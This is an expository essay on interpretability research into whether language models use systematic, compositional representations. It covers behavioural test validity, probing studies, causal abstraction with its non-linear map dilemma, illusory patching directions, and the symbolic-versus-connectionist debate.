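A model's written explanation can change much more than the method behind it. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave models programming problems and replaced ordinary words with obscure jargon, one word at a time. They used a separate language model to measure the cosine distance between each new explanation and the original. When that distance was 0.30 or more, a difference noticeable to a reader, the code still passed the original tests in more than half of cases.

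Code could pass and still be wrong for the edited problem. In one case, the edits changed "characters" to "phonemes" (units of sound) and then "morphemes" (units of meaning), but the models kept splitting the text at spaces. Their explanations mentioned the new terms while the code carried out the old task. The comparison was also between successive versions of the problem rather than steps in a single chain of reasoning, so it doesn't show how much a term's meaning drifts during an inference.

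An investigator shouldn't infer from new wording that the model has changed a term's meaning, or from repeated wording that the meaning has stayed the same. The argument about bats uses the same key word in both premises, but with different meanings.

### Changes that help or harm an inference

The vector for "blick" can change without harming the inference. If the change adds the information that daxes are blicks, it may be how the model connects the premises. A change in how the term is encoded is also harmless if the next step can use the new encoding. If it can't, the inference may fail there, as it did in the small networks trained without an identity bridge.

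A change in how a model interprets a word helps when the new meaning fits the prompt, as it did for "attack" in the puzzles. It is also correct when a zoologist and a carpenter use "blick" differently, as long as the model does not then combine their statements. It is harmful when the speakers mean the same thing by the word but the model changes its meaning between premises.

If a model starts interpreting "attack" as "pick up" halfway through its reasoning, any conclusions it reached under the old meaning may be wrong, even if the change is useful. The model has to work them out again before relying on them.

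## What success or failure on these tests proves

Tests of a model's answers and tests of its activations can give conflicting results. A model may answer every question about daxes and wugs correctly even though no edit to its activations changes one class without changing others, or a probe may recover the whole taxonomy from a model that answers badly. Interventions don't always resolve the conflict, because an edit can produce exactly the predicted answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

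### When answers and activations disagree

The conclusions we can draw about representations from a behavioural result depend on whether the test is *valid*, meaning that a system can pass it only by using the ability being tested. Vegner and colleagues distinguish three cases: systematic behaviour on a flawed test, systematic behaviour on a valid test, and failure on a valid test.

The twenty questions about the original taxonomy are a flawed test because a system can pass by comparing only levels of generality. Vegner and colleagues add that failing a flawed test is not evidence that a system lacks structure.

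If a model behaves systematically on a valid test, Fodor and Pylyshyn would conclude that it has systematic representations, because they thought such behaviour very unlikely to arise in any other way. Vegner and colleagues say the result is evidence of systematic representations for anyone who shares that view, but that proof requires looking inside the model. They add that a model that behaved systematically without systematic representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. No behavioural test could distinguish such a model from one with systematic representations, because both would give the right answers.

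A model that fails a valid test may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and be unable to use them. Vegner and colleagues consider the second problem a greater concern in more complex systems, because one unsystematic component between the representations and the output is enough to spoil the answer. They suggest that some of the low scores on COGS arose partly in this way because of the dataset's design.

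In practice, validity is a matter of degree. Two long parallel chains rule out the generality strategy, but a model might still pass by using a strategy nobody has thought of.

### Structure without success, and success without structure

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared answers and activations in the same models. They took a base model, a version trained to follow instructions and a larger model from each of four families: LLaMA2, CodeLLaMA, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma2. The twelve models had 2 to 14 billion parameters and are now several generations old. Each faced three sets of questions about phrases:

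- AddOne tests whether an inference survives an added adjective. A runner who set a new record set a record, but the arrest of an alleged thief need not be the arrest of a thief.
- PLANE tests whether an adjective carries over to a broader class. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal.
- CompComb tests whether a model is misled by spelling. A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat isn't.

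The models' scores varied widely. On AddOne, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 scored 77.97 before instruction training and 18.01 after, while the larger Qwen model scored 12.62. The highest score on PLANE was 42.67. Accuracy on CompComb ranged from 45% to 96%, and larger models often did worse.

Results from the activations varied less. Dhar and colleagues trained linear probes on every fifth layer to predict the right answers for AddOne and PLANE, and compared the directions of word vectors for CompComb. The results were consistently above a random baseline and differed little between base, instruction-trained and larger models. The researchers conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but don't reliably use it to answer correctly.

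The scores suggest a less interesting explanation for some of the failures. For AddOne and PLANE, Dhar and colleagues report weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" according to how often each is correct. A model that always gives the same answer, and is right on a share *p* of the items, scores

weighted F1 = 2p² ÷ (1 + p).

A model that always gives the same answer would score 33.33 if yes and no are equally common, and five of the twelve models scored exactly that on PLANE. On AddOne, three models from different families all scored exactly 78.49, which a model could get by always giving the same answer if that answer were right about 85% of the time. Always giving the opposite answer would score about 4. The steep falls on AddOne may therefore mean that a model switched its default answer, not that it lost an ability. If so, neither the high nor the low scores measure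 composition well.

The probes also had an advantage over the models, since they learned from labelled examples what the questions were asking for. A probe might even do some of the combining itself, using separate information about "small" and "elephant". Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that probing doesn't show whether a model uses what the probe finds, and recommend activation patching as a next step. Millière and Buckner describe a standard by which a pattern of activation counts as a representation only if it carries information about something and guides what the system does with it. Dhar and colleagues tested only the first condition.

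A model can also score fairly well without a compositional solution. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) examined a transformer that did reasonably well on new combinations in artificial datasets. The model made some use of syntactic features, but the part of the network that generalised better also depended on non-syntactic ones. The paper concludes that the model's solution was non-compositional.

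A network may also fail on new combinations because its systematic code covers only familiar ones. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, an older method that stores one vector for each word. In a well-known example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to the vector for "queen". But word2vec is a lookup table, so if "queen" had never appeared in the training data, training would not have moved its vector to the right place, however orderly the other vectors were.

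### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal tests need a standard for when a network implements an algorithm, and *causal abstraction* provides one. As Millière and Buckner explain it, a network implements an algorithm if its internal states map onto the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

In one simple task, a system sees four items and must answer yes if both the first pair and the last pair match, or if neither does. For red, red, blue, green, the answer is no because only the first pair matches. One algorithm stores whether the first pair matches. Another stores only the first item and makes all the comparisons at the end. Both are always right, so a behavioural test can't distinguish them.

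Suppose an investigator interrupts each algorithm and replaces its stored value with the one it would have stored for an input that begins yellow, yellow.

| What the algorithm stores | Original value | Replacement | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the left pair matches | yes | yes | no |
| The first item | red | yellow | yes |

Replacing the first item effectively changes the input to yellow, red, blue, green. Neither pair matches, so the two comparisons give the same result and the answer becomes yes.

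To make the same swap in a network, the investigator needs an *alignment map*. This is a reversible function that rewrites an activation as another list of numbers of the same length, with some of the numbers assigned to the stored variable. The investigator replaces those numbers with the ones from the other input, reverses the map and lets the network finish. The score is

interchange intervention accuracy = (swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer) ÷ (all swaps).

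If the network gives the predicted answer in 90 of 100 swaps, the score is 90%. Distributed alignment search, which Rodriguez and colleagues used to study property inheritance, learns the map from examples of such swaps.

### Why an unrestricted map can always succeed

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits how complicated the map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test becomes trivial, because some map will align any network with any algorithm for its task. The proof has five assumptions:

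- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

In the proof, each activation identifies its input, so the map can work out what the algorithm would have stored for that input and write it into the assigned numbers. A swap then creates a combination of numbers that may not come from any real input. Because there are only countably many inputs, most possible activations are unused, and the map can send the new combination to an unused one from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only converts the result into an output.

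Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited set of examples, but their experiments suggest that this is often possible. They used small neural networks as maps and aligned them with a three-layer network on the four-item task. Even when that network was untrained and had random weights, interchange intervention accuracy exceeded 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing on a yes-or-no task.

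Flexible maps scored even higher with Pythia language models. The models had to read that Juana and Kristi had found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, then name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm stored whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned. Flexible maps reached nearly 100% on randomly initialised models of every size tested. They also aligned the algorithm with fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, although neither could do the task. The theorem's last assumption was evidently unnecessary in practice.

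An investigator with a flexible enough map could therefore "find" the inclusion chain in a model that had never learned English. The investigator might also use the same map to find a chain in which wugs are daxes.

### What a linear map restores, and what it assumes

Restricting the map to rotations and reflections of the activation space makes it possible for the test to fail. In the network trained on the four-item task, these linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while flexible maps did nearly perfectly at every layer. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear maps' scores rose roughly in step with the model's performance during training, whereas an eight-layer flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start.

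The restriction assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that the model stores each variable along particular directions in its activations. If a model stores inclusion in some curved arrangement, a linear map may miss it, but an unrestricted map can find structure that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. They are inclined to read the Pythia results as support for linear representations, but say they can't justify that intuition formally.

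*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that repeat sequences using non-linear "onion" representations. It also reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. That absence is only moderately reassuring, since most searches have used linear tools.

Linear maps can produce false positives as well. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so the map itself may have learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable an investigator is looking for. With one of the more expressive linear maps, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

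Testing the map on new words is a useful check. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. For the taxonomy, an investigator could train the map on some invented words, test it on others, and repeat the procedure on a randomly initialised copy of the model. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three further safeguards: giving each variable a separate part of the network, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. The paper warns that these reduce the problem but do not remove it.

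### Effects that the unedited model never produces

Even a patch along a single straight direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch can change the answer as predicted although the model doesn't use the patched direction. If *a* and *b* are the activations for two prompts and *v* is a direction of length one, patching from *a* into *b* along *v* gives

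patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v.

Suppose the activation consists of two numbers, x and y. The model sets x to 1 when the prompt places daxes inside wugs and to −1 when it doesn't, but later layers don't use x and get the answer from somewhere else. For both kinds of prompt, y is 0, but if it were 1, later layers would make the model answer yes.

| Intervention on the prompt where the answer is no | Activation (x, y) | Answer |
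|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | no |
| Replace the whole activation | (1, 0) | no |
| Patch along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | yes |

The patch along the diagonal works only because x differs between the prompts and y can affect the answer. Makelov and colleagues call the direction of x *disconnected* because nothing downstream depends on it. They call the direction of y *dormant* because it could change the output but normally doesn't vary. An investigator who saw only the final answer would think that the diagonal direction represented inclusion.

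Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a real model, on a task like the one about Juana and Kristi. It lay in a *feed-forward* sublayer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching the illusory direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire sublayer increased it by 8%. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in feed-forward sublayers, because the matrix that carries information out of them discards a large share of the possible directions.

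On the same task, they found a direction in the *residual stream*, the running vector that each layer updates, and confirmed its role with experiments that traced the mechanism as well as the final effect, so they don't conclude that patching directions is useless.

In 2024 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the effects Makelov and colleagues call illusory can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues had described one way this could happen. A sublayer might contain two sets of directions that both carry the variable and normally cancel each other out, so that patching one of them reveals real structure. They thought this was unlikely to be a general explanation, because nearly every feed-forward sublayer between two communicating parts of a model would then have to contain such a pair.

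The diagonal patch also leaves the model in a state that neither prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that many common interventions do this. For some claims, the departure from natural states is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can be "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway. The paper proposes an extra training term that keeps edited activations close to natural ones along the relevant directions. So far the method has worked only in simple settings, and it also penalises harmless departures. Separating harmless departures from pernicious ones is difficult because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

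Checking the size of the edited activation isn't enough. In the example, (0, 1) has the same length as each of the two original activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* makes the general point that a learned patch can activate a dormant pathway without being larger than natural activations.

Patching the whole activation at the same place is a better check, but it isn't conclusive, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than the whole patch. An investigator can also remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patch along what remains. A direction that the model uses should keep most of its effect. In the example, only the direction of y remains, and the two prompts agree on it, so the effect vanishes. Many of the experiments on hierarchy and binding use random directions as a control, but outperforming them doesn't rule out this illusion.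 A direction that a search has selected for its power to change the answer will usually outperform random ones whether or not the model uses it.

### From constituents to symbols

A model passes all the tests if it handles long parallel chains of invented classes, if editing a single constituent changes exactly the predicted answers, and if the controls rule out flexible maps and dormant pathways as explanations. Passing would be strong evidence that the model's representations have parts with their own meanings and that the arrangement of those parts affects what the model does, which is most of what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

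Success on these tests wouldn't satisfy critics who demand an explanation of systematicity, since nothing in a network's design guarantees it. McCoy and colleagues offer part of an answer. They found similar structure in networks of several designs, trained on different tasks, so training seems to produce it fairly generally. They add that the structure may depend on data from people who already use symbols.

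Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a connectionist network either fails to be systematic or succeeds by implementing a Classical symbol system, in which case it adds nothing to the theory of thought. *Implementationalists* would welcome a model that passes every test as a successful implementation. Their best argument is that a symbolic description predicts what the network will do. For example, the equation that McCoy and colleagues fitted to GPT-OSS usually predicted how edits would change the model's answers. If symbols support such predictions, the vectors look like the hardware that implements them, as transistors implement a computer program.

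A Classical machine that writes "A&B" has "A" on its tape, whereas the vector for a sentence is only the sum of its role-filler products. An implementationalist can reply that each filler can still be recovered from the vector and still affects the answer. The disagreement is then about what counts as containing a part, and more experiments may not resolve it.

*Eliminativists* hold that symbols describe thought only roughly and that theories of thought can do without them. They can point to systems with no built-in symbols that now lead in fields such as language, mathematics and programming. Their best evidence from reasoning tests is the pattern of errors. Models extend a property more readily to typical members of a class, confuse neighbouring pairs in a long list, and reason worse when premises contradict what they learned in training. A system that works with graded similarities would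 be expected to make these errors, whereas a purely symbolic theory has to explain each of them as interference from something else.

Eliminativists can also question how widely the evidence for symbols applies. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a simple symbolic program could perfectly solve every task they analysed, so a symbolic description was most likely to succeed on those tasks. It could still have failed, as it did when the roles were unsuitable and in networks built without a systematic code.

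McCoy and colleagues defend a position between these two, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1988 and called *limitivism*. On this view, networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. Their main evidence is that about nine in ten of their edits to GPT-OSS worked. That rate is too high for the symbols to be irrelevant, but they argue that it is too low for a true symbol system. As further evidence, they cite that the reconstruction network did better with the equation's output than with real activations.

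However, imperfect measurement could produce the same success rate. Even if GPT-OSS contained exact symbols, some edits would fail if the investigators had chosen slightly wrong roles. Limitivism is also hard to refute as long as it doesn't specify which limit matters. McCoy and colleagues mention the amount of training, the size of the network, numerical precision and the absence of noise, which lead to different predictions.

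Woydt and colleagues reject the premise that all three positions share, that some neural network has learned human-like systematic compositionality. Their evidence is strongest against the small meta-learning network they tested, whose errors were inconsistent even between strings with the same structure. Their denial would extend to current large models only if those models made similar errors on valid tests. The denial also depends on the standard for success. Millière and Buckner observe that part of this dispute is over whether a model should match an ideal symbol system or people, who aren't perfectly systematic either.

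Raphaël Millière argues that the dilemma is false. According to the undated abstract of a talk he gave at the Australian National University, modern networks do compute over representations with constituent structure, and in a way that doesn't depend on content. They use attention to combine vectors through what he calls *fuzzy variable binding*, rather than joining discrete symbols as a Classical system does. If he is right, networks can be systematic without being Classical, and we can learn something new from their success about how thought might work.

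An implementationalist might answer that graded hardware doesn't make a system non-Classical. Voltages in a computer also vary continuously, but its circuits keep restoring them to one of two standard levels, so the variation never affects the program. To test whether a language model does something similar with "blick", an investigator could add a small disturbance to the activation for "blick" after the first step of a chain and measure how much of it remains after the second. The table lists the results expected under each position for this experiment and two others.

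| Experiment | Exact symbols | No symbols | Approximate symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturb "blick" slightly between steps | the model removes the disturbance | the disturbance spreads and shifts later answers | the disturbance shrinks but doesn't vanish |
| Replace activations with an exact symbolic code | answers stay the same | answers get worse | logical tasks survive or improve, and tasks that need graded similarity may suffer |
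| Test larger or better-trained models on invented classes | errors reflect limits such as memory, whatever the classes | errors continue to follow resemblance and familiarity | the influence of resemblance on logical questions fades |

A defender of any position can loosen these predictions by adding assumptions about memory or noise. Fuzzy binding fits the predictions in the column for approximate symbols, so the experiments wouldn't separate Millière's view from limitivism, but they would show whether either view describes the model better than exact symbols do.

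The eliminative position is the hardest to confirm by searching for constituents and failing to find them. A search that uses linear maps can miss constituents that have a non-linear form, while one that uses unrestricted maps will find constituents even in a random network. An eliminativist would do better to produce an equation that has no fillers or roles, has no more adjustable parameters than McCoy and colleagues' equation, and predicts both the effects of new edits and the model's mistakes more accurately.
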